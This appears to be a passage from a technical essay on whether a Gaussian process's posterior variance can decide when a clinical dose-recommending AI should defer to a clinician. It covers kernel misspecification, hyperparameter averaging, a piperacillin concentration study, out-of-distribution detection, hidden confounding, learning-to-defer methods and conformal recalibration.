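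Extremely smooth functions, whose coefficients shrink exponentially, are an exception, and a modest fixed enlargement of the stated uncertainty is enough for them. The effect of dose alone may be that smooth for many drugs, but the combined effect of dose, genes, kidney function and other medicines is less likely to be.

Hadji and Szabó also ran simulations with ordinary regression data and a single input between 0 and 1. The true function has a sharp peak at about 0.32. They repeated each experiment 100 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true function at three points. The table shows the results for 100 observations, along with the two corrections they propose.

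| Method | Interval coverage at 0.25 | At the peak | At 0.75 | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum likelihood | 84% | 1% | 98% | 0.40 |
| Interval multiplied by ln n | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.82 |
| Scale parameter multiplied by ln n | 98% | 35% | 99% | 0.75 |

More data made the standard method worse. With 1,000 observations, coverage fell to 57% at 0.25 and to zero at the peak. Results were similar for yes-or-no outcomes, the kind the lung system predicts. Coverage at the peak fell from 29% with 100 observations to 12% with 500.

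The first correction multiplies the width of every interval by ln n, which is 4.6 for 100 observations. It restores coverage, but the intervals become too wide to be very useful. The second multiplies the scale parameter by ln n before computing the intervals, which shortens the length-scale. Hadji and Szabó prefer the second because its intervals are less than half as wide, though they still missed the peak most of the time.

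The peak is a harsh test because it is sharper than the peaks of most dose-response curves. But a recommender searches for the dose with the best predicted outcome, so errors near peaks matter more than errors elsewhere. A GP that is too smooth flattens peaks, which understates the benefit of the best dose if the curve shows a drug's benefit, or the risk to the patients most exposed to harm if it shows risk.

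Assuming too rough a function does much less damage. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2017) shows that a GP's intervals are mildly cautious when its prior is rougher than the true function. With one evenly spread input, the coverage of 95% intervals settles at 97% to 98% as the data grow. The proof assumes that the noise variance is known. For a deferral rule, this favours a kernel that allows rougher functions, such as one from the Matérn family, whose parameter ν controls smoothness. Low values of ν give rough functions, and very high values approach the squared exponential.

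But the right smoothness does not guarantee the right width. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, gave the GP the correct kernel and length-scale and left only the prior variance to maximum likelihood. The true curve was fixed and had a finite RKHS norm, as in the guarantees for safe dosing. Without noise, the estimated prior variance is

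squared norm of the fitted curve / number of observations

The fitted curve's norm can't exceed the true curve's norm, so if the true norm is 5, the estimated variance scale is at most 0.25 with 100 observations and 0.025 with 1,000. The intervals narrow faster than the worst-case error, so they become unreliable. Wang proved that when the data are noisy, a GP tuned this way can't have both reliable intervals and predictions that improve at the best possible rate.

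### Averaging over the hyperparameters

Instead of using one estimate, a modeller can average over all plausible hyperparameters, weighted by how well each set explains the data. This has no exact formula. Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, compare two approximations: drawing a random sample of plausible values, and fitting a simple distribution to them. The total variance is then

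average of the posterior variances + variance of the posterior means

As *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?* (2021) points out, averaging increases the stated uncertainty compared with treating one estimate as correct.

In the 12-variable example, suppose a new patient has a posterior mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2 with a length-scale of 1, but a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.0 with a length-scale of 0.3. If the two length-scales are equally plausible, the average variance is 0.6 and the disagreement between the means adds 0.16, for a total variance of 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the recommender would defer to a clinician, but it would not defer if it used only the longer length-scale. If the longer length-scale is four times as plausible as the shorter one given the data, the total variance falls to 0.46 and it would not defer.

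Averaging over candidate kernels suits a cautious deferral rule, and with a few dozen patients it is well worth the extra computation. The weights still depend on a prior for the length-scales, which matters most when there are few data. The average also covers only the candidate kernels, so if they are all squared exponential and the true function is rougher, the average will have the same error. Hadji and Szabó's theorem on overconfidence concerns fitted hyperparameters, but their guarantee for the averaged version also requires enlarging the credible set in proportion to ln n.

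### When the truth is rougher than the kernel

A June 2026 simulation in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (Rivera, 2026) separates the two sources of error. Rivera generated functions of two inputs with Matérn kernels and fitted a squared exponential kernel to 36, 49 or 100 noisy observations. He repeated each experiment 1,000 times and checked the 95% intervals for the true function at three points. The lung system's 67 patients fall within this range of sample sizes, but the system has six times as many inputs.

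The table shows the range of coverage over the three points and three sample sizes when the observations lie on a regular grid. The middle method adds an allowance for uncertainty about the hyperparameters, which it estimates by refitting the GP to data simulated from the fitted model. Averaging over a posterior distribution is a different way to address the same uncertainty.

| True function | Standard GP variance | With allowance for hyperparameter uncertainty | Rivera's correction |
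|---|---|---|---|
| As smooth as the kernel assumes | 91–95% | 94–96% | 96–99% |
| Slightly rougher (ν = 5/2) | 84–91% | 89–94% | 93–97% |
| Moderately rougher (ν = 3/2) | 76–88% | 85–93% | 88–95% |
| Much rougher (ν = 1/2) | 62–75% | 69–88% | 83–92% |

When the kernel is right, most of the shortfall in coverage comes from uncertainty about the hyperparameters, and allowing for it brings coverage close to 95%. When the true function is much rougher than the kernel assumes, this allowance is too small, and it shrinks as the data grow. For a point in the middle of the grid, coverage with the allowance was 76% with 36 observations and 69% with 100. Rivera proved that more data do not correct this, because uncertainty about the hyperparameters fades roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the extra error from this kind of mismatch in smoothness approaches a positive constant.

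Coverage was generally worst in the middle of the data, where observations surround the new case. The GP's stated variance is lowest there, so a deferral rule would be most likely to accept the AI's dose. With 100 observations and the roughest functions, the true squared error in the middle was 4.3 times the stated variance. At that ratio, a stated variance of 0.2 would correspond to an expected squared error of 0.87, so a rule that defers only when the stated variance exceeds 0.5 would accept a case that should be deferred.

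Rivera's correction rescales the GP's variance according to its errors on observations left out of the fit. It randomly divides the data into fifths, predicts each fifth with a GP fitted to the other four, and repeats this for 20 random divisions. For each observation, it subtracts an estimate of the noise from the squared error and divides the result by the GP's stated variance. It limits these ratios to between 0.5 and 4, smooths them over neighbouring cases, and multiplies the GP's variance for a new case by the smoothed ratio. If the smoothed ratio is 2.25, the interval becomes 1.5 times as wide. The correction also widens the intervals when large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

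The correction makes intervals too wide when the kernel is right, but Rivera argues that this does less harm than the overconfidence it prevents, because the assumed smoothness is seldom exactly right. That seems reasonable for a deferral rule, where excess width leads to some unnecessary reviews. Even with the correction, coverage stayed below 95% for the roughest functions. The method also needs neighbouring cases to estimate the ratio, and with 12 variables and 67 patients there may be none. Rivera suggests that more than three inputs may require a different way of smoothing. Rivera did not compare the correction with conformal methods, which set intervals directly from past errors.

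These intervals are for the underlying function. Intervals for an individual patient's outcome may be less affected, because a GP that is too smooth tends to count real variation as noise. Its predictive variance, which includes noise, may then be about right while its posterior variance, which the simplest deferral rule uses, is much too small.

### A test on antibiotic levels

Hospital data can produce the opposite error. In *Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models*, Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues (2022) predicted blood concentrations of the antibiotic piperacillin in intensive care patients. They had 752 measurements from 282 patients at Ghent University Hospital, and kept 42 patients for testing. The models predict concentrations rather than recommend doses, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a blood test.

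The study compared a GP with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One tree model predicted the concentration. Two others predicted a high and a low percentile for each patient, and the gap between these gave the standard deviation. Each method had one version for use with an earlier blood test and another for use without one.

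To measure calibration, Verhaeghe and colleagues took intervals at every level from 0 to 100%, averaged the difference between actual and stated coverage, and doubled the result. The score is positive when the intervals are too wide and negative when they are too narrow. The table also includes an external test on patients from Groningen.

| Test | Model | Typical error (root mean square, mg/L) | Average stated standard deviation (mg/L) | Calibration score |
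|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent, no earlier blood test | Trees | 34.3 | 23.5 | +0.01 |
| Ghent, no earlier blood test | GP | 37.4 | 41.2 | +0.29 |
| Ghent, earlier blood test | Trees | 32.9 | 18.0 | +0.04 |
| Ghent, earlier blood test | GP | 34.0 | 28.9 | +0.28 |
| Groningen, no earlier blood test | Trees | 43.9 | 25.5 | −0.62 |
| Groningen, no earlier blood test | GP | 65.0 | 42.8 | −0.39 |
| Groningen, earlier blood test | Trees | 28.1 | 17.6 | −0.31 |
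| Groningen, earlier blood test | GP | 31.6 | 28.2 | +0.08 |

(The paper prints the −0.62 without its minus sign, but the text describes the score as highly negative.)

In Ghent, the GP and the trees were about equally accurate, but the trees' distributions were around 40% narrower and much better calibrated. The GP's score of +0.29 means its intervals contained the true concentration about 15 percentage points more often than stated.

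Verhaeghe and colleagues blame the single noise level, which made the GP's standard deviation nearly the same for every patient. In the version with an earlier blood test, the standard deviation varied between patients by only 0.9 mg/L, compared with 8.6 mg/L for the trees. They conclude that the GP's uncertainty has no real clinical value.

The errors support their explanation. Without an earlier blood test, the GP's average standard deviation of 41 mg/L was close to its root mean square error of 37. If the errors had followed a bell curve, their average size would have been about 30, but it was 23.5. So most errors were small and a few were very large. The GP uses a single noise level for both, which makes the intervals too wide for most patients and probably too narrow for those who are hardest to predict. All the models did worse at high concentrations, where the drug may become toxic.

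A GP with input-dependent noise would address much of this criticism. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) presents one that uses the fitted model's errors to estimate how the noise varies. In simulations, it was better calibrated than GPs with a single noise level and about as accurate. It was built for large datasets, and Verhaeghe and colleagues had only 601 training measurements. Still, those measurements contained enough information for the trees to learn useful differences between patients.

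A simpler option is to fit the GP to the logarithm of the concentration, so that the same noise level gives wider intervals at higher concentrations. A standard deviation of 0.43 on that scale matches the GP's typical error in Ghent. With that value, the interval one standard deviation either side of the prediction runs from 33 to 77 mg/L for a prediction of 50 mg/L, and from 130 to 307 mg/L for a prediction of 200 mg/L.

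Letting the noise variance depend on the inputs would improve the posterior variance too. In the example of one past patient with the same inputs, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 1 raises the posterior variance from 0.09 to 0.5. A rule could then require more past cases before accepting a recommendation for types of patients whose outcomes vary widely. The study doesn't test such a rule, because it reports only the total uncertainty, most of which is probably noise.

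No noise model would have prevented the failure in Groningen, where the external data consisted of 46 measurements from 15 patients. Most patients in Ghent received 16 g of piperacillin a day, while those in Groningen with similar kidney function received 12 g. The GP did not use the dose as an input because the Ghent data had only one dosing scheme. When it had no earlier blood test to use, it overestimated the Groningen concentrations by 51 mg/L on average. Its typical error rose from 37 to 65 mg/L, but its stated standard deviation rose only from 41 to 43 mg/L.

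Subtracting the average overestimate leaves a scatter of about 40 mg/L, close to the GP's stated uncertainty. That uncertainty was therefore about right for the variation between patients but left out an error that affected nearly all of them. The median concentration in Groningen was 50 mg/L, well below the researchers' target range of 91 to 160 mg/L. For a patient at that median, the average overestimate would raise the prediction to 101 mg/L, so an underdosed patient would appear to have enough of the drug.

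The GP was still better calibrated in Groningen than the trees, whose narrow distributions were less likely to cover an unexpected error, but with so few patients this comparison is only suggestive. For the 12 Groningen patients who had an earlier blood test, the GP's typical error was 32 mg/L and its intervals were only slightly too wide overall. The earlier concentration already reflected the lower dose, so the model had some information about the dose even though dose was not an input.

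## When does the variance stay low for a patient the model gets wrong?

A deferral rule based on posterior variance can miss an error in two situations. First, the patient may be unusual in a way that the inputs, the kernel or the preparation of the data hides. For example, the piperacillin model's uncertainty was almost the same in Groningen as in Ghent, because the hospitals gave different doses and dose was not one of the model's inputs. Second, the patient may closely resemble past patients but respond differently from them, or from what the data about them suggest.

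### Variance and the density of past patients

When the difference does show in the inputs, the squared exponential kernel works well. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) explain why in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Past cases reduce the prior variance by a weighted sum of kernel values, which resembles a kernel density estimate. Such an estimate measures how common each kind of case is by placing a small bell curve on every past case and adding up the curves. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of past cases.

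The resemblance is closest when past patients are far apart. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of σ²,

posterior variance ≈ 1 − (sum of squared kernel values) / (1 + σ²)

and each squared kernel value is exp(−d²/ℓ²), a bell curve centred on a past patient. Where patients crowd together the variance levels off near zero, so it hardly distinguishes a common type of patient from a very common one. For deferral that doesn't matter much, since both have plenty of data.

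The variance rises for patients whose inputs are far from those of past patients, which protects against input shift even when there is a lot of data elsewhere. If the hospital had unlimited past patients, all with the same inputs as each other, the variance would still exceed 0.5 for a new patient more than 0.83 length-scales away from them.

But this protection depends on the length-scales, and a fitted length-scale can hide an unusual value. Suppose every past patient had a kidney clearance between 80 and 120 ml a minute, and clearance made no difference to the outcome within that range. The marginal likelihood then favours a very long length-scale for clearance, say 1,000. A new patient with failing kidneys and a clearance of 15 is only 0.065 length-scales from the nearest past value. With one past patient who is otherwise identical and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance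 is 0.095, against 0.091 for a perfect match. The variance stays low because the kernel applies the same length-scale at every clearance, although the data only showed that clearance doesn't matter among healthy kidneys.

More inputs also weaken the link, and the lung system has twelve. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, expect the density estimate to deteriorate massively as the number of inputs grows.

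### Kernels that do not follow the data

With other kernels, the posterior variance may be unrelated to the density of the data. D'Angelo and Henning give a thought experiment in which a model allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. A few observations identify the right one, and the uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including in regions with no data. Posterior variance grows away from the data only if the prior contains functions that agree on past patients but differ on new ones.

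Their main examples come from neural networks. A network with random weights becomes a GP as its layers grow infinitely wide, and its kernel depends on the activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, a standard choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, the kernel is

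kernel value = c × |x| × |x′| × [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where |x| and |x′| are the distances of the two cases from the origin, θ is the angle between them as seen from there, and c is a constant. The distance between the two cases does not appear in its own right, and the prior variance isn't constant, since it grows with the square of the distance from the origin.

Suppose a hospital has treated only young children and people in their eighties, and the modeller measures age as the difference from the average age of 45. A patient aged 45 is then at the origin, where this kernel gives a variance of exactly zero, even though no past patient was within decades of that age. A squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 15 years would give this patient almost the full prior variance.

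Constant terms in the network make the failure less extreme, but D'Angelo and Henning found that the variance from ReLU kernels still did not follow the distribution of the data. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones. In a test of a model trained only on images of handwritten digits, the highest variance for a digit was much higher than the lowest variance for a picture of clothing. The variances of the two groups therefore overlap, but a comparison of extremes doesn't show how often a threshold would fail.

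Some activation functions do better. A cosine activation gives a kernel that behaves much like the squared exponential. Networks built from bell-shaped units also come close, but their prior variance shrinks far from the origin, so the most extreme patients could get a low variance.

A modeller can't choose a kernel on predictive accuracy alone, because accurate prediction can conflict with detecting inputs unlike the training data, as D'Angelo and Henning show. They fitted two GPs to data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the squared error of the squared exponential kernel on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood. But its uncertainty stayed low far beyond the data, because a periodic kernel builds in the assumption that the pattern continues. This is good extrapolation if the pattern does continue, but a deferral rule is meant to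 catch the cases where it doesn't.

The same conflict arises in dosing. *Gaussian Processes for Observational Dose-Response Inference* (Dailey, 2024) models an outcome as the sum of two GPs, one for the person's characteristics and one for the dose. In a simulation with 250 people, 90% intervals from this additive kernel contained the true average dose-response curve 95% of the time, compared with 77% for an ordinary squared exponential kernel.

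The additive kernel is a poor basis for deferral because it can give a low variance for a dose that no similar patient has taken. Suppose ten robust patients have taken a low dose, ten robust patients a high dose, and ten frail patients the low dose, but no frail patient has taken the high dose. The model predicts a frail patient's outcome on the high dose by taking the frail patients' result on the low dose and adding the difference in outcome between the two doses in robust patients. If the GP over patients and the GP over doses each have a prior variance of 0.5, the noise variance is 0.1, and the two types of patient and the two doses are many length-scales apart, the posterior variance is 0.03. An ordinary squared exponential kernel over patient and dose together gives 1.00. With the additive kernel, the rule would therefore accept a high dose for a frail patient with no evidence that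 frail patients tolerate it.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest a check that a hospital could adapt. The hospital would generate random patient records as if low variance meant high data density, then see whether they resemble the real data. If a pharmacist reviews fifty generated records and finds patients who could hardly exist, the variance is low where it shouldn't be.

### Learned features and measured detection rates

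When inputs are images or long records, modellers often pass them through a neural network first and give the GP the numbers from one of its inner layers. The GP then computes distances between patients from those numbers, which may be the same for very different patients.

Even a familiar clinical formula can give two very different patients the same value. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates a man's kidney clearance as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine). With a creatinine of 1 mg/dl, a 40-year-old who weighs 60 kg and a 90-year-old who weighs 120 kg both have an estimated clearance of 83 ml a minute. If a Gaussian process has only this number as its input, the kernel treats the two men as identical. A trained network has a similar effect in more dimensions, because it learns to keep the differences that mattered among past patients and may discard one that matters only for new patients.

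In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) measured how well a GP on such a layer detects unfamiliar inputs. Wenbo Sun, who led the lung radiotherapy study, is a co-author. The team trained networks to classify images, fed a layer of 32 numbers into squared exponential GPs, and compared the GP's prediction for each new image with its predictions for familiar ones. They used only familiar images to set the threshold, so that about 90% or 95% of those images would pass. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images the method flagged.

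| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flagged when about 90% of familiar images pass | Flagged when about 95% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 83% | 76% |
| Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | House numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | Textures | 62% | 42% |
| Photographs of objects | Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 69% | 51% |
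| Photographs of objects | Scenes (Places365) | 53% | 31% |
| Photographs of objects | House numbers | 29% | 18% |

The method caught all of the house-number images with the network for digits but only 18% of the same kind of image with the network for objects, when flagging images at random would have caught about 5%. So whether a rule detects an unfamiliar case depends heavily on the features. Chen and colleagues prove that the method flags any input far enough from the training data, but they measure that distance in the chosen layer. They recommend a layer with as many dimensions as possible, provided the GP still classifies about as well as the original network.

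These results compare reasonably well with those of other methods. Two methods that also used no unfamiliar examples flagged less than 1% of unfamiliar images for the object network. A third flagged 61% to 87% in most of those tests, but it used unfamiliar examples to set its threshold, and it flagged none of the photographs or house numbers for the digit network.

A dose recommender might detect unfamiliar cases less well than Chen and colleagues' image model, because their score uses the GP's mean as well as its variance. Familiar images had means of about 10, and an unfamiliar image's mean fell back towards zero, so the mean alone was enough to identify it. In a dosing model, zero is usually just the average outcome, so only the variance can indicate that a patient is unfamiliar.

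Suppose 20 of a clinic's next 1,000 patients are unlike any in the training data, and the rule flags 40% of those 20 and 5% of the rest. It would defer 57 cases to a clinician, of which 8 would be unfamiliar patients and 49 ordinary ones. The other 12 unfamiliar patients would get the AI's dose.

### Distance lost before the GP is fitted

The lung system cuts off every variable at its 70th percentile, which also erases differences between patients. Sun and colleagues did this to avoid sparse regions in the training data, then scaled each variable to run from 0 to 1. They don't say whether the system processes new patients' data the same way, but systems normally process new data as they did the training data.

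If preprocessing caps an input at a limit, a patient far above the limit gets the same value as one at the limit. Suppose the limit for tumour volume is 100 ml and a new patient's tumour measures 400 ml. Without the cap, the scaled value would be 4, three units above the limit. With a length-scale of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and one past patient at the limit who is otherwise identical, the posterior variance is almost exactly 1 without the cap and 0.09 with it.

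About 20 of the 67 past patients were above the limit on each measured variable, and the cut gives them all the same value on that variable. A patient with the largest tumour ever seen is therefore placed, on that variable, where the data look densest. If the nine variables other than the genes were independent, 96% of new patients from the same population would have at least one value above its limit. Real variables are correlated, so the share is probably lower, but the cut would still discard some information about most patients. It would also erase any gene variant that fewer than 30% of patients carry.

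Leaving new patients' values unclipped would restore the warning, but the fitted model would still treat the outcomes of the 20 largest tumours as outcomes at 100 ml. It is better to clip values only for the prediction, if clipping improves it, and to check the raw values separately. Even a simple test that defers whenever a raw value is outside the range of past patients would catch the 400 ml tumour if no past tumour was that large.

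Checking the inputs cannot reveal a condition that the hospital never recorded. Suppose 2% of patients have an undiagnosed enzyme deficiency that makes the outcome 3 units worse, and the noise variance among everyone else is 1. Among 400 past patients with the same records, eight have the deficiency. They lower the GP's mean by 0.06 and raise its estimate of the noise variance to about 1.18, and the posterior variance is 0.003. The next patient with the deficiency gets a prediction that is 2.94 too high, but the rule accepts the dose because the variance is the same as for any other patient with those records. Only the clinician might notice the deficiency, perhaps from the patient's family history, and the rule does not defer the case to them.

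### Familiar patients with a new response

A change in laboratory method alone can cause response shift. Suppose a tacrolimus recommender uses the latest blood concentration and aims for 10 ng/ml, and the laboratory introduces an assay that reads 20% lower than the old one. A patient whose true concentration is 10 is now recorded as 8. Many past patients had that value, so the variance is low. The system raises the dose by a quarter, which takes the true concentration to 12.5 if concentration is proportional to dose. The new assay then reads 10, which matches the target.

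A change in co-treatment can cause a similar error. If a ward begins giving transplant patients an antifungal drug that slows the breakdown of tacrolimus, each dose produces a higher concentration than before. If the antifungal is one of the model's inputs, the kernel computes a lower similarity between the new patients and the earlier ones, and the variance rises. If it isn't, the new patients' inputs look like those of earlier patients, so the variance stays low even though the predicted concentrations are too low.

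Adding recent patients to the data solves the problem only slowly. Suppose 400 similar patients took an old formulation, the noise variance is 1, and a new formulation lowers the average outcome by 0.5. After 20 patients on the new formulation, the GP's mean has moved by only 0.02, so the prediction is still 0.48 too high. The posterior variance has fallen slightly because the data now include 420 similar patients instead of 400.

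Including the date as an input is a partial remedy. With a length-scale of one year, patients from two years ago have a kernel value of 0.14 with today's, so they have less influence on the prediction, and the variance rises if no new evidence replaces them. This works for gradual change but not for a sudden one, such as a new formulation introduced overnight. Yesterday's patients are only one day away, so the date barely lowers their kernel value with today's patients and the variance stays low. A sudden change can be detected only from outcomes recorded after it, and methods that recalibrate on recent patients need those outcomes too.

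*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) accounts for changing conditions when deciding whether to defer. It covers treatments with many steps, such as a stay in intensive care, and uses records of clinicians' decisions to model how patients' conditions evolve. At each step, the method compares deferring now with deferring one step later, and defers now if waiting would not improve the long-term outcome. This can bring in a clinician before it is too late to help the patient, which a threshold on the current variance cannot do. But the paper acknowledges that the method needs a good model of the environment, and that such a model is hard to estimate when the environment is changing. The method can anticipate the kinds of change found in the records, which usually do not include a new assay.

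### Confounded data and growing confidence

Hidden confounding is worse than response shift in one respect, because the data are misleading from the start. Suppose half of all patients look ill in a way that nobody records, and these patients do 1 unit worse than the others on any dose. Doctors give a high dose to 70% of the patients who look ill and 30% of the rest. Ill-looking patients then make up 70% of those on the high dose but only half of all patients, so the average outcome recorded on the high dose is 0.2 units lower than it would be if every patient got that dose.

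If the noise variance is 1 and the prior is wide enough to ignore, the GP's posterior variance with n similar patients on the high dose is about 1/n. The table shows how often the GP's 95% interval for the average outcome contains the true value.

| Similar patients | Posterior variance | 95% interval | Actual interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | ±0.98 | 93% |
| 25 | 0.04 | ±0.39 | 83% |
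| 100 | 0.01 | ±0.20 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.0025 | ±0.10 | 2% |

More data narrows the interval around the wrong value. A rule that defers when the posterior variance exceeds 0.02 would send the clinician the cases with 4 and 25 predecessors, whose intervals are not far off, and accept the cases with 100 and 400, whose intervals are mostly wrong.

Comparing the two doses jointly helps with other errors but not with this one. The low dose looks 0.2 better than it is and the high dose 0.2 worse, so the comparison is off by 0.4. If the high dose is actually better by 0.3, it appears worse by 0.1. With 25 patients on each dose, the low dose has a 64% chance of being better under the GP, and a rule with an 80% threshold defers. With 400 on each, the chance is 92%, and the rule recommends the low dose, which is worse.

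A GP can go wrong in a similar way even when the record contains every confounder. If sicker patients usually get higher doses, the model may attribute part of the effect of sickness to the dose. Dailey calls this regularization-induced confounding, and attributes it to loose priors that don't separate the two effects. In the hardest of his simulations, none of which had hidden confounders, 90% intervals from the ordinary squared exponential kernel contained the true average dose-response curve only 43% to 53% of the time. That simulation was based on real data about a programme for premature infants. His additive kernel raised the figure to between 54% and 60%. It also uses an estimate of the dose each person was likely to receive, which helps separate the effect of the dose from the effects of the characteristics that made that dose likely.

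### Putting a limit on the hidden factor

Since no test on the data can rule out hidden confounding, the usual approach is to assume a limit on its strength and ask what range of effects remains possible. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden factor can change the odds of treatment:

1/Λ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Λ

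In the example, the odds of a high dose are even given the record alone. For ill-looking patients the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and for the others they are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The limit therefore holds with Λ = 2.33. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Given Λ, we can compute the highest and lowest average outcomes consistent with the data. To find the highest, we give extra weight to the best outcomes among patients on the high dose, as though such patients were under-represented there. With even odds and Λ = 2.33, the best 30% of outcomes get a weight of 1.67 and the rest get 0.71. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, this raises the average by 0.33. By the same argument, the lowest value is 0.33 below the average. The true value was 0.2 away from the average, so it lies within this range.

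Unlike the GP's interval, this range does not shrink as the data grow. For the difference between the two doses it is −0.1 ± 0.66, which includes both signs, so the interval rule of Gutman and colleagues would defer no matter how many patients there were. But it would also defer whenever the estimated difference was smaller than 0.66, which must include many ordinary dose adjustments. If the hospital assumed Λ = 1.1, the range would be only about −0.18 to −0.02, and the system would recommend the worse dose instead of deferring.

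*When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) uses such ranges to train a policy with three options: treatment A, treatment B, or deferral. The penalty for giving a treatment is the best average outcome the other treatment might have, minus the worst this one might have. In the paper's cautious version, the penalty for deferring is the worst average outcome that the treatment the doctor did not give might have, minus the patient's actual outcome. This penalty is therefore low for the kinds of patients with whom doctors have done well. If Λ is 1 and data are plentiful, the ranges shrink to single values, and the penalty for deferring is never lower than the penalty for giving the better treatment, so the policy never defers.

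The paper proves that the decision with the lowest cost is at least as good as both the doctor's choice and the simple interval rule's choice, provided the ranges contain the patient's own outcomes under both treatments. This is a strong assumption because the ranges are for averages. In the example above, a range of ±0.33 would contain an individual outcome only about a quarter of the time. The guarantee therefore mainly suggests that the costs favor better decisions, and the evidence that the method works comes from its experiments.

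In the first experiment, with 2,000 simulated training patients, the hidden factor had a true Λ of about 12. Ghoummaid and Shalit tried assumed values from almost 1 to about 55, and their policy did better than the simulated doctors at all of them. Two earlier methods did so only when the assumed value was near the true one. This matters because nobody knows the true Λ in a hospital. But the experiment favored deferral because the hidden factor was whether the treatment would help that particular patient. For a patient whose recorded data gave even odds, the simulated doctor therefore chose correctly 92% of the time.

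The second experiment took the characteristics of real premature infants, simulated their outcomes, and hid one characteristic from the model. The simulated expert always chose the better treatment if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases, and otherwise followed the original choices. The policy did best when it deferred about 60% of cases, so it had apparently learned which cases the expert handled well. At equal deferral rates, it beat the interval rule, which does not use the expert's record of success. With a very high assumed Λ, the policy came close to simply following the expert.

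Ghoummaid and Shalit suggest that a hospital could choose the Λ that gives a deferral rate its staff can handle, instead of estimating it. This is practical, but Λ then depends on staffing, not on how badly confounded the data are.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, object that the cost of deferring depends on a single noisy outcome. They imagine a patient for whom treatment A has a range of 5 to 15 and treatment B a range of 8 to 18, and whose doctor chose B. If the outcome was 17, deferring costs −12, and if it was 9, deferring costs −4. Both are far below the cost of giving A (13) or B (7), but how strongly the model is taught to defer varies threefold by chance. This variation should largely average out over many similar patients, so the objection matters most for small data sets, which are common in dosing.

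Their own method does not use the individual outcome and sets the target probability of deferral to the overlap between the ranges divided by their combined length. For this patient, that is 7/13, or 0.54, while treatments A and B get probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. The method chooses the option with the largest of the three numbers, so a policy that matched these targets would give treatment B. In the data on premature infants, the method achieved better outcomes than Ghoummaid and Shalit's and deferred less than a third as often. The example suggests that it defers less because one of the two treatments always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the targets never favour deferral unless the overlap is more than half the combined length. For this patient, treatment B could still be worse than A by as much as 7 units, and the interval rule would have deferred.

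Both methods choose between two treatments. To use either for a continuous dose, a hospital would have to reduce the decision to two options, such as raising the dose or leaving it unchanged. Both also assume that clinicians will decide deferred cases as the clinicians in the records did. Ghoummaid and Shalit recognise that this may not hold once the system is in use.

The argument for deferring under hidden confounding is that doctors had access to whatever influenced their past decisions. Often this is useful information, such as how ill the patient looked. But *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives race as an example of a factor that can affect access to treatment and is typically missing from patient records. When the hidden factor is of that kind, deferring returns the decision to the same practice that biased the data.

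## Can recalibration repair the rule?

Recalibration compares a GP's predictions with the outcomes of patients not used to fit it, then corrects the stated uncertainty. It can give intervals the right width on average, even when the kernel is wrong. But the usual correction multiplies every patient's uncertainty by the same number, so it does little to change which patients the rule defers.

### Stretching the intervals

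The best-known method is conformal prediction, which works with any predictive model. For a GP, the modeller gives each held-out patient a score:

score = |outcome − posterior mean| / predictive standard deviation

Each held-out patient's score is the absolute prediction error divided by the GP's standard deviation. For 90% intervals with n held-out patients, the modeller multiplies n + 1 by 0.9, rounds up to a whole number k, and takes the k-th smallest score, q. A new patient's interval is the posterior mean plus or minus q standard deviations. With 19 held-out patients, k is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 2.5, the interval is about 1.5 times as wide as the GP's own 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard deviations each way.

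The interval then contains a new patient's outcome with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the true function and the kernel, provided that the new patient and the held-out patients are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that any of them could equally well have been the new one (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024, *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*). The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20 scores, and in 18 of those places it is no larger than q.

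The recalibration guarantee applies only if new patients' doses are chosen in the same way as the held-out patients' doses, which their doctors chose. A hospital undermines this condition as soon as it follows the dose recommender, because the AI then chooses some of the doses.

The scores use the predictive variance, so noise can hide an error in the posterior variance. If the noise variance is 0.9 and a GP gives a posterior variance of 0.02 when the true squared error of its mean is 0.10, recalibration stretches the predictive standard deviation by only about 4%. Stretching the posterior standard deviation by the same amount raises the posterior variance from 0.020 to 0.022, still far below 0.10, so a rule with a threshold on posterior variance would hardly benefit.

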